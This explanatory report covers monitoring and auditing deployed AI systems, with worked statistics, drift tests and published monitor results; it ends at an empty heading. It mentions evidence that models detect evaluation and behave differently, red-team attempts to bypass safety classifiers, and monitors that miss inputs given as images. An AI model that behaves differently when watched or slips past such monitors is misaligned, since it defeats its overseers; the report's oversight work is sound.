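# Overseeing Deployed AI Systems with Live Monitoring and Periodic Audits

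## What are live monitoring and periodic audits, and why use both?

Live monitoring means automatically observing a deployed AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs, fast enough to allow a response. A periodic audit is a scheduled, documented examination of the system and its controls against stated criteria, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the operator's own policy.

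In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) treat a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation, so a trial on a few hundred real customers counts. Their report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, uses "monitoring" for any measurement after that point, so the term would include audits too. The narrower term "live monitoring" covers only observation that leaves time to act.

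A hypothetical retailer of household appliances has an AI chat assistant that handles 1,000,000 customer conversations a month. A safety rule in its instructions forbids it to tell customers to keep using a product that the maker has withdrawn as a fire hazard. The assistant breaks that rule in 1,000 of the month's conversations. Bad answers can be costly even when nobody gets hurt. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) cites a 2024 case that held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot.

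The retailer runs a monitor, which is a rule, a classifier or a second AI model that checks each conversation and may raise an alert. After an alert, software may hold back the reply, or a staff member may phone the customer. The retailer also keeps a log of what the assistant received, produced and did. Once a year, an auditor reads a sample of that log and checks how engineers configured the monitor, who receives its alerts and what those people did about them. If a fire makes the news between yearly audits, or the retailer switches to a new underlying model, the retailer can order a triggered audit, an unscheduled audit that follows an alert, an incident or a major change.

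Continuous auditing uses automated tests, run in or near real time, to give auditors evidence between full audits. It can look like live monitoring because software reads fresh data in both cases, but the results go to different people. The assistant's operators use monitoring alerts to stop bad replies, while auditors use continuous audit results to judge whether the operators maintain their controls properly.

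Auditors need some distance from the operators. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation. It adds that outsiders tend not to find a company's internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

### One check at two moments

Alamdari and colleagues distinguish the two methods by timing. Monitors run continuously during operation and report a violation at once, while auditing is mainly retrospective. Alamdari and colleagues also express the distinction mathematically, which shows how similar the two methods can be.

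A property *f* is a function that takes a sequence of input–output pairs and returns a verdict of satisfied, violated, or not settled yet. A monitor is a program that computes *f* on the history so far. A log auditor takes a finished log of *n* pairs, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and returns the series of verdicts *f*(*p*₁), *f*(*p*₁, *p*₂), and so on up to *f*(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ). Anyone with a monitor can therefore build a log auditor by running the monitor on the first pair, then the first two, and so on to the end of the log.

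One sample rule for a customer-service system is that it should not ship a product until payment is confirmed. A monitor can catch a breach when the system orders the shipment, and can block the shipment if the order has to pass the monitor first. A log auditor running the same check finds the breach after the goods have left. But the auditor can also apply checks that didn't exist at the time, such as running a rule written in June over the log for January.

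Neither live monitoring nor periodic audits can detect a violation if the rule sets no time limit. For example, a finite log can never show a violation of "If a valid invoice arrives, it must eventually be paid", because the payment might still come later. Whoever writes the rule has to add a deadline before a monitor or an auditor can report a breach.

The equivalence holds only for questions that can be answered from a log. An audit in the ordinary sense also covers things that chat transcripts don't show, such as whether anyone reads the monitor's alerts. Verma and colleagues list datasets, models, technical documentation and interviews with staff among the things an external auditor may examine.

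The field has no settled usage for "monitoring" and "audit". A participant at one of the workshops behind the NIST report asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship between the two among their open questions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses "auditing" for a process that runs continuously after release, which is closer to monitoring or continuous auditing as defined above.

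### Where the combination came from

The idea of pairing occasional audits with automated checks comes from accounting. Auditors traditionally reviewed transactions after the fact, in cycles such as once a month. As company records moved into large databases, some researchers proposed putting the auditor's tests inside the software. Groomer and Murthy's *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989, reprinted 2018) described "embedded audit modules", sections of code within an application program that capture information of interest to auditors as the program runs. A Bell Labs paper, *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), presented a system for auditing large databases and contrasted it with the traditional approach.

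*Continuous Auditing* (Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi, 2018) describes the mature form of the method. Software compares every transaction, not just a sample, with a benchmark, which is either a fixed rule or a statistical model of past transactions. It sends any transaction that deviates to a human auditor as an exception. If there are no exceptions, the auditor assumes that the controls are working.

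An absence of exceptions is reassuring only if the benchmark covers the things that can go wrong, and a benchmark learned from old transactions assumes that new ones should look like them. A fraud that was already routine when the model learned its pattern would raise no exception. The accounting literature also offers less proof than its age might suggest. Chan and colleagues call adoption in practice "nominal" and say that nobody had yet studied empirically whether continuous auditing improves audit quality. They did expect it to move closer to the transaction itself, the way a card company analyses a charge before approving it, and at that point it becomes live monitoring.

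In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) applied the concept to AI, having found no established literature on the combination. They argue that a conventional audit assesses a system at one point in time, and a system that keeps learning may comply on the day of the audit but not later. They concede that many AI systems use fairly static models with periodic updates, so the argument is strongest for adaptive ones. They checked existing AI audit tools and frameworks against six criteria drawn from the accounting definitions and found few that were directly suitable. They also expected the method to serve mainly internal auditors, because it needs continuous access to the system.

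### Why testing before release is not enough

Rao and colleagues give several reasons why testing a system before release does not, in practice, remove the need for later checks. Most pre-release tests take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, so passing a test once does not guarantee that the system will behave the same way again. There is also evidence that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

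Vadlamani and colleagues point out that conditions also change after release. The data a system receives can shift, users can adapt to its outputs, and people can use it in ways nobody planned for, as happened with Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. For the retailer, even a perfect test in January would have missed a kettle that its maker withdrew in February. The researchers also note that a deployed product usually combines several models, data sources and other software, so a benchmark score for one part gives a limited view of how the whole behaves. Developers can also game benchmarks, much as Volkswagen engineered its diesel cars to pass emissions tests.

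Rao and colleagues sort the things one could watch into six categories. The examples below apply these categories to the customer assistant.

| Category | What it asks | Example for the customer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of quoted delivery dates that match the order database |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and minutes of downtime during a sale |
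| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? | How often customers misread an answer and have to ask again |
| Security | Can attackers exploit it, or users misuse it? | Attempts to trick the assistant into revealing another person's order |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws, standards and policies? | Whether staff delete chat records by the date that policy sets |
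| Large-scale impacts | What are its wide downstream effects on people? | Whether customers writing in a second language get refunds less often |

The categories overlap, as the NIST report acknowledges. The fire-hazard rule could sit under functionality or compliance.

The list came out of a consultation. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted a set of categories from an initial 23 papers, partly by comparing their own draft with drafts from three language models. The center then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for federal agencies (33 attendees), outside experts (26) and a larger consortium (157). The report gives the total as over 250, though these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the literature review grew to 87 papers. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than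 of the literature, and security a smaller share. The report is therefore good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it did not measure how often deployed systems fail or how well any monitor works.

### Terms for judging a monitor

Ground truth is the correct answer or actual outcome against which an evaluator judges an output. For the assistant, it is whether a conversation really broke the fire-hazard rule, and deciding that takes a careful reader who knows which products are unsafe. A real retailer would therefore not have the figure of 1,000 violations. Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth as a barrier to monitoring, and cite research which found that labels for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable.

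Recall is the share of actual failures that a monitor flags, which in this example is the fraction of the 1,000 rule-breaking conversations that raised an alert. Precision is the share of the monitor's alerts that are actual failures. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags by mistake, in this example out of the other 999,000 conversations. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate because both concern false alarms, but when failures are this rare, a monitor can have a very low false positive rate and still have low precision.

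An audit's conclusion can depend on the measure it uses. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show that auditors working from the same data can reach opposite conclusions unless someone fixes the criteria first.

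Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour or the relation between its outputs and actual outcomes. The assistant's inputs would change if customers started asking about a new range of heaters. Its behaviour would change if a supplier updated the underlying model and it began answering old questions differently. The relation between its outputs and outcomes would change if a maker withdrew a toaster, because the same reply to the same question, once harmless, would now break the safety rule.

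### The case for using both

A live monitor can read all million conversations in time to stop a dangerous reply, but it responds only to what its designers built it to detect. If the retailer's monitor checks each conversation against a list of withdrawn products that nobody has updated since spring, it will miss every conversation about a product withdrawn in summer. Its dashboard will show a fall in alerts, which will look reassuring.

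An auditor who compares the list with the makers' safety notices would find the fault in an afternoon. The auditor can also read conversations that raised no alert, which is the only way to estimate recall, since reviewing the alerts alone can measure only precision. But an audit is slow, covers only a sample, and can't show that the system will work correctly the following month. For example, it would miss a product withdrawn the day after the auditor leaves.

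Another reason to add audits is that they can be independent of the operator. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common. Even high recall does not resolve that concern if the operator designs, runs and reports on the monitor.

The case for using both methods is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about how they work. None of these sources compared operators who use both methods with operators who use one. The NIST report collects opinions, Vadlamani and colleagues wrote a position paper, and the accounting researchers had not tested their own version of the idea. The two methods also share inputs, which limits how well one can catch what the other misses. If the assistant's log leaves out the product name, the monitor and the auditor may both miss the same violation. They may also share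 a mistaken criterion, such as a rule that covers fire hazards but omits electric shocks. An audit helps with that only if its remit includes the rules themselves.

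## How does live monitoring catch individual failures?

A customer asks the appliance retailer's assistant, "The base of my white kettle gets very hot. Can I keep using it?" The assistant finds the kettle in her order and replies, "Yes, that's normal." The maker withdrew that model last month because the base can catch fire, so the reply breaks the safety rule. To catch the failure, the retailer has to log the exchange, score it, compare the score with a threshold, raise an alert, review it and respond.

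### From the log to the response

The log has to include the order record the assistant looked up as well as the chat text, because neither message names the kettle model. For other rules, the monitor may need the time of each event, any photos the customer attached, and any action the assistant took in another system, such as a refund. The retailer should also record which versions of the AI model, its instructions and the withdrawn-products list were in use, along with the monitor's score and the reviewer's decision. Otherwise an auditor can't work out later why an alert did or didn't appear.

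Collecting all this is difficult. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring, because the parts of an AI system often run on separate machines. The model's developer, the company that hosts it and the company that offers it to customers may each hold only part of the information. Logs can also contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.

Developers may also fail to log the measurements that an auditor would want. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, all of which showed some attention to principles such as privacy and fairness. It analysed 5,733 calls to software libraries built for such purposes, of which 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% fairness. Yet the projects didn't log the resulting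 measurements, such as differences in outcomes between groups of people. Public code may differ from commercial products, but these developers had already shown some interest in the subject. The researchers proposed a list of measurements to log and asked practitioners about it, though only 22 replied, a participation rate of 0.8%.

Once the exchange is in the log, the monitor scores it. Suppose the kettle reply scores 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the retailer has set the alert threshold at 0.7. The software raises an alert and puts the exchange in a reviewer's queue, along with the order record and the rule. The reviewer checks the kettle against the maker's safety notice and confirms the violation.

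The retailer now has several possible responses:

- **Block:** software withholds the reply.
- **Pause:** engineers switch off the assistant's answers about kettles while they investigate.
- **Roll back:** engineers restore the previous version of the model, or reverse an action such as a refund.
- **Notify:** staff phone the customer and tell her to stop using the kettle.

Blocking works only if the monitor finishes before the customer sees the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor, built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It first checks the user's prompt, then checks the reply in small batches of tokens (words or parts of words) as the model produces them. If the monitor gives a high score, it stops the rest of the reply.

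The monitor also scores each batch together with the prompt, which matters in the kettle case too. The customer's question and the reply, "Yes, that's normal," are both harmless on their own. A monitor that received only customers' messages or only replies would therefore miss the violation.

The retailer also needs to decide in advance who may pause the assistant and who phones the customer. One participant in the NIST workshops said it's unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly.

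### Rules, classifiers and AI judges

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, such as one that raises an alert whenever the order record contains a withdrawn product and the reply contains "yes" or "safe to use". Engineers can read such a rule and see exactly why it fired. But this one would miss "I wouldn't worry about it" and wrongly flag "It is not safe to use".

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise wordings that nobody wrote into a rule. It may be a separate language model that developers have trained further for this one task. A cheaper option is a probe, a small model that takes the monitored model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and turns them into a score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help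 with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe computes

score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*w* · *x*ⱼ)

where *x*ⱼ is the list of internal numbers at token *j*, *w* is a list of weights learned in training, and *n* is the number of tokens.

Because this formula takes an average, one dangerous sentence in a long conversation hardly raises the score. The probe that the researchers selected for further experiments instead takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest result. A retailer that rents its model from a supplier usually has no access to the model's internal numbers, so it would need the supplier to run the probe.

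An AI judge is a general language model that receives the conversation and a written description of the rule, and returns a verdict. It needs no training examples and can handle unusual wording, but running a second large model on every conversation can double the cost. The judges Kramár and colleagues used returned only yes or no, which left no threshold to adjust. The researchers tried eight other prompts for the judge and found no significant improvement.

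### Rules about sequences of events

Some violations depend on the order in which things happen, and no single message reveals them. Alamdari and colleagues designed a family of algorithms called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance) for such cases. An engineer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation that adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Do not ship the product until payment is confirmed" becomes

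¬*ship* U *paid*

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". *Ship* and *paid* are propositions, statements that can be true or false at each step. TRAC then repeats the following steps while the system runs:

1. It takes the latest input and output.
2. A labeller, which can be ordinary code or a language model, decides which propositions are true at this step.
3. TRAC rewrites the rule to leave only what must still hold from the next step on. For an "until" rule, the new rule is: *paid* is true now, **or** *ship* is false now **and** the old rule still holds.
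4. If the new rule comes out as true, the verdict is "satisfied". If it comes out as false, the verdict is "violated". Otherwise, the verdict is "not settled yet".
5. Whenever the rule changes, TRAC stores the step, the labels and the remaining rule as evidence for the verdict.

Here is how it works for a customer who orders a heater:

| Step | Event | *ship* | *paid* | Remaining rule | Verdict |
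|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer orders a heater | False | False | ¬*ship* U *paid* | Not settled yet |
| 2 | She writes "I've paid", but the bank has confirmed nothing | False | False | ¬*ship* U *paid* | Not settled yet |
| 3 | The assistant orders the shipment | True | False | False | Violated |

At step 3, *paid* is false and *ship* is true, so both halves of the "or" are false. If the bank had confirmed the payment at step 2, the shipment would have satisfied the rule.

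The labeller is the weak point. If it marked *paid* as true at step 2 because the customer said so, TRAC would return "satisfied" and raise no alert about the shipment. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a "violated" verdict is always correct if the labels are perfect, but a language model's labels will sometimes be wrong. The basic algorithm also keeps its first final verdict forever, so they added a version that resets after each final verdict and can count repeated violations.

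They tested this version on logs from AI agents in three simulated, text-based environments. The agents had to deliver 20 packages by truck, cook a meal, or complete a measurement with a thermometer, while following rules such as "package 2 should be delivered before package 1". The researchers compared AI judges, which received the log and the rules in plain English, with TRAC, which used a language model only as the labeller. They scored each approach over 40 runs with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

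TRAC scored highest in all three environments. With a small model as the labeller, it did better than the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving some judges the correct labels for every step didn't reliably help them, which suggests that they struggled to keep track of the sequence. Labelling accuracy was 77–79% in the truck environment, 87–99% in the cooking environment and 98–99% in the thermometer environment.

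The comparison favors TRAC because the researchers defined the correct answers by running TRAC with perfect labels. That is reasonable if the formula correctly expresses what its author meant, but the experiment couldn't test whether it did.

In another experiment, the researchers gave language models artificial logs and asked whether event B ever followed event A. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy fell to nearly chance as the gap grew. The strongest models handled this question well but lost accuracy on a more complex rule with 16 possible paths.

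Basic TRAC reports a violation only once the step has happened. A predictive version samples several possible continuations, checks each one, and treats the share that break a rule as the risk. In the experiments, it looked three steps ahead. If the risk was too high, the researchers tried three kinds of intervention:

- generating five possible outputs and choosing the one with the fewest predicted violations
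- adding a reminder of the rule to the prompt
- replacing the output with one from a copy of the model whose only instruction was to obey the rules

At least one of these reduced violations in every combination of model and environment, without a significant loss in task performance. But the researchers deliberately avoided models so capable that they rarely broke the rules, so a more reliable system might benefit less.

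### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the retailer's monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Of the 1,000 conversations that break the fire-hazard rule, it flags 900. Of the 999,000 harmless ones, it flags 9,990. That makes 10,890 alerts, of which 900 are real, so precision is about 8%. The general formula is

precision = (*r* × *p*) / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

where *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate and *p* is the share of conversations that contain a failure. Here *p* is only 0.1%, so the harmless conversations dominate the result. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the retailer would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

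The retailer could also move the threshold. The table shows what might happen, using invented recall and false positive rates:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Alerts | Real alerts | Missed failures | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 5% | 50,920 | 970 | 30 | 2% |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 900 | 100 | 8% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 1,699 | 700 | 300 | 41% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.01% | 500 | 400 | 600 | 80% |

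Raising the threshold makes each alert more likely to be real, but more of the dangerous replies get through. The best setting depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The retailer might accept 12 alerts for every real one when checking for fire hazards, but probably not when checking for mildly rude replies.

Kramár and colleagues made such a judgement when they set their threshold. They chose the value that minimised a weighted average of error rates on a validation set, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions that resembled attacks. Ordinary traffic got the highest weight because real attacks are very rare.

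A second monitor can also check the first one's alerts. Suppose it keeps 95% of the 900 real alerts and dismisses 86% of the 9,990 false ones. That leaves 855 real alerts and about 1,400 false ones, which raises precision from 8% to 38%. But recall falls from 90% to 85.5%, because the second monitor also dismisses 45 real alerts.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured this effect in the sorting of computer-security alerts. When Gemini 4 checked the output of carefully tuned rules, false alarms fell from 13.3 to 3.3 a day and recall stayed at 67%. In other set-ups, the Gemini models also discarded real attacks, and recall fell from 53% to between 30% and 41%. Even the best set-up missed a third of the attacks, because the second stage can't recover attacks that the first stage doesn't pass on.

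### How well do developers' monitors perform?

Kramár and colleagues measured their own monitors on test sets of cybersecurity prompts. The table shows recall, calculated from their false negative rates. "Simple probe" refers to the probe that averages over the whole prompt.

| Test set | Measure | AI judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Selected probe | Simple probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False positive rate | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
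| Harmless security questions | False positive rate | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Ordinary long prompts | False positive rate | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Short attack requests | Recall | 91.4% | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| Long attack requests | Recall | 93.9% | 97.0% | 0.9% |
| Attack requests over several turns | Recall | 86.5% | 73.7% | 36.7% |

The simple probe looks adequate on short prompts but is almost useless on long attack requests, so testing it only on short prompts would have badly misled an operator. The researchers also combined the selected probe with the AI judge, letting the probe decide the clear cases and the judge decide the roughly 8% that were unclear. The combination had a lower overall error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

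These findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini, but the figures don't show how those probes perform on live traffic. Experts wrote some of the test prompts, and the researchers generated others artificially. All the monitors in the table checked only users' inputs, so the results provide little evidence of how well monitors catch a bad reply to an innocent question.

Anthropic's figures come from real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues ran their monitor in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system's verdicts on live traffic normally don't affect users. A probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a second classifier. For those exchanges, the final score was 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

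That 0.05% is a flag rate, which counts both correct and mistaken flags. If harmful queries are rare, the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, because false alarms are only part of the flags. But the flag rate doesn't show how many harmful queries the monitor missed. For example, the "very high" threshold in the retailer's table also flags 0.05% of conversations but misses 600 of the 1,000 violations.

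Cunningham and colleagues compare their result with the 0.38% rate reported for an earlier Anthropic system. But their own comparison of four systems gives 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for an intermediate design, so the final version didn't have the lowest rate. They chose it because it was the cheapest to run and the hardest to defeat.

The paper reports a test of the monitor rather than its recall on live traffic. People made about 198,000 attempts to get past the monitor over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The previous generation of the system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The new system's rate is lower, but one success is too few to estimate it precisely.

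False positive rates also depend on who is using the system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's earlier system, reports a rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. A low average across all users could therefore hide frequent refusals for professional chemists. Similarly, the retailer's false alarms would probably fall mostly on customers who ask sensible questions about safety.

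### What live monitoring misses

A monitor can only score the content it receives. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text-only monitors on 300 inputs presented as images, 100 harmful and 200 harmless, and neither monitor flagged any. The same monitors could tell harmful from harmless inputs when they were given as text, and a monitor that could process images did about equally well with both formats. If the retailer's customers can send photos of their appliances, a text-only monitor might therefore flag none of the photos, even harmful ones.

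Some activity happens outside the monitored system. Rao and colleagues note that employees with access to an approved AI tool may still use personal accounts with other services. If one of the retailer's employees pasted a customer's question into one of those services, the retailer's log would not record it.

People can also evade monitors on purpose.

Other harms don't appear in any single conversation. Suppose the assistant refuses refunds more often to customers who write in a second language. A reviewer who read the refusals one at a time might find each one reasonable and approve them all. The pattern appears only when someone compares refusal rates between groups, which requires the log to record the language and the outcome. The NIST report cites research that raises a similar concern about incident reports, which may not capture harm that is spread across thousands of people and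 invisible in each case. Statistical tests on many conversations can detect some of these patterns.

Finally, an alert may be correct but come too late. The best set-up in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* took a median of 95 seconds to detect an attack. That is quick for a security team, but an AI agent could send an email or issue a refund in far less time. Human review is slower still, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems. At 10,890 alerts a month, the retailer's reviewers would receive about 360 a day, and the customer might use her kettle several times before anyone reviewed her alert.

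For actions that are hard to undo, the retailer can make the assistant wait until the review is finished. But every false alarm then delays a harmless customer, and with a 1% false positive rate, that would happen 9,990 times a month.

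## How can monitoring show that a system has changed?

A monitor that scores one conversation at a time may not reveal that the retailer's assistant has become less reliable since spring. Suppose the share of wrong answers about returns rises from 1% to 3%. Reviewers have seen similar wrong answers before, and only the rate has changed. To find the change, the retailer has to compare conversations over time, then work out whether the difference is more than chance and whether it matters.

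### What can change

*WATCH* (2025), which presents a monitoring method, gives a medical example of drift in a system's inputs. It treats a shift in a hospital's patients as benign if they become slightly younger than those in the model's training data, but as harmful if they become much older.

A change in inputs need not reduce performance, because the overall error rate is an average over types of question:

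error rate = Σ (share of questions of type *g*) × (error rate on type *g*)

If the assistant gets 1% of fan questions and 1% of heater questions wrong, its overall error rate is 1% whatever the mix. But if it gets 5% of heater questions wrong, its overall error rate rises from 1.4% to 3% when heater questions go from 10% to 50% of the total in winter.

The correct answers can also change while the questions stay the same. If the retailer shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, the answer "You have 30 days" becomes wrong. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained before vaccines existed to predict deaths from COVID-19. After vaccination, it would dangerously overestimate patients' risk.

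Finally, a supplier can change the model behind its API, which customers' software uses to send prompts and receive replies. Suppliers often offer a fixed version, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that they may still change the hardware or software that runs it, or modify the model to block new attacks.

No single check covers all of this:

| Change | Comparing inputs over time | Checking answers against ground truth | Repeating fixed prompts |
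|---|---|---|---|
| Customers ask about new products | Detects it | Detects it only if the error rate changes | Misses it |
| The returns period falls to 14 days | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it, because the replies stay the same |
| The supplier updates the model | Misses it | Detects it only if the error rate changes | Detects it if those replies change |

### Why repeated checks produce false alarms

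A common way to look for change is to test recent conversations against an earlier sample. At the 5% level, such a test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If the retailer runs an independent test every month for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

With daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 79% within 30 days. Tests that share data aren't independent, so the figure may differ, but the risk still grows with each test. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if it is repeated forever, even on a stable model.

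*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common monitoring set-up that repeats a significance test at the 5% level on the latest results whenever a new one arrives. This set-up raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Small samples make false alarms more likely. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five drift detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on a standard income dataset, without introducing any drift. One of them, the population stability index, sorts each variable into ten ranges and compares the share of records in each range with a reference sample. With 50 records a day, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records, it did so on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 on none. Fifty records leave only about five in each range, so chance alone can change the shares a lot.

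A detector may also raise few alarms because it is insensitive. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of many features of two samples, raised almost no false alarms at its default settings. But it also missed nearly all the drift that Singh later introduced, including a 20-year shift in people's ages.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the planned tests, so each of twelve monthly tests would run at about 0.4%. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes small changes harder to detect, and the retailer must decide in advance how many tests to run. Singh writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same counts with and without it. Even without the correction, the detectors averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days, so there was little to reduce.

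### A test that stays valid at every look

Some tests allow the retailer to look after every case. Suppose a reviewer labels randomly chosen answers about returns as right or wrong. The retailer accepts a failure rate of up to 1% and wants to notice a rise to 3%. It keeps a score that starts at 1 and follows three rules:

- For each failure, multiply the score by 0.03/0.01 = 3.
- For each success, multiply it by 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98.
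- Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a 3% failure rate, divided by its probability at 1%. An invented run might look like this:

| Cases labelled so far | Latest results | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.00 |
| 41 | 40 successes, then a failure | 1.33 |
| 72 | 30 successes, then a failure | 2.16 |
| 93 | 20 successes, then a failure | 4.30 |
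| 104 | 10 successes, then a failure | 10.5 |
| 120 | 15 successes, then a failure | 23.2 (alarm) |

If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It goes up and down, but it doesn't grow on average. If the true rate is below 1%, it shrinks on average. A process that never goes below zero and never grows on average is a non-negative supermartingale. If it starts at 1, Ville's inequality applies:

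P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Setting α to 0.05 gives the alarm level of 20. The inequality holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20. If her chance were higher, she could stop at £20 and take home more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Because the inequality limits the chance of ever reaching the alarm level, it holds however many times the retailer checks the score.

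The time to detect a real change depends on how fast the score grows. At a true failure rate of 3%, its natural logarithm rises by an average of

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per case. An alarm requires a rise of ln 20 ≈ 3.00, and dividing this by 0.0132 gives roughly 230 labelled cases. The true average is nearer 260, because the last failure triples the score and usually carries it past 20. At 20 reviewed answers a day, that is about 13 days.

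One weakness of this simple version is that it suits only the specific rate it was built to detect. At a true rate of 2%, detection takes more than 1,500 cases on average. If the true rate is above the 1% limit but below about 1.8%, the score tends to fall, so there may never be an alarm.

The other is that a long period of good service pushes the score down. After 1,000 cases with ten failures, the score is about 0.0001, and detecting a rise to 3% would then take more than 900 further cases. The retailer could restart the score at 1 every month, but each restart carries its own 5% risk of a false alarm, so twelve restarts could bring the yearly risk back to 46%. Raising the alarm level to 240 would keep the yearly risk at 5%, but detection would take about 450 cases instead of 260.

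The guarantee also depends on how the retailer picks the conversations to label. If reviewers label only those that look suspicious, the failure rate in their sample will exceed 1% even when the assistant is working normally.

### Betting that two groups are treated differently

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applies the decades-old mathematics of such tests to auditing the fairness of deployed AI systems. In the paper's test, an imaginary sceptic bets that a system treats two groups differently. If her money grows enough, that is evidence that the system does.

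The method could help the retailer find out whether its assistant refuses refunds more often to customers who write in a second language. The retailer pairs one refund request from each group and multiplies the score by

1 + λ(*a* − *b*)

where *a* is 1 if the assistant refused the second-language customer and 0 if it didn't, *b* is the same for the other customer, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.2, the score rises by 20% when the assistant refuses only the second-language customer and falls by 20% when it refuses only the other one. If refusal rates are equal, the score doesn't grow on average, so Ville's inequality applies again.

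Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that sets λ before each pair, based only on earlier results, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the size of the gap between the groups, Δ, in advance. The number of pairs needed grows roughly with 1/Δ², so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as much data.

The researchers tried the betting test on credit, census and insurance data, using models that were unfair to one group. They compared it with an ordinary test repeated on each new batch of data. Without a correction for repeated testing, the ordinary test occasionally detected the unfairness faster, but only with a false positive rate above 50%. A corrected version halved the permitted error rate with each repetition, which made it slow. The betting test kept its false positive rate at or below the chosen level and was almost always the fastest at any given rate.

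Another experiment switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test's guarantee still held, while the corrected ordinary test sometimes exceeded its limit. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the betting test may still miss a gap that opens briefly and then closes.

A gap in refusal rates may also have an innocent explanation, such as one group making late requests more often. The method can limit the comparison to customers with similar requests, but someone has to decide which differences are legitimate. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) considers an auditor who can only send queries to a model, and tries to reach a reliable verdict with as few queries as possible.

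### When the correct answer comes late or never

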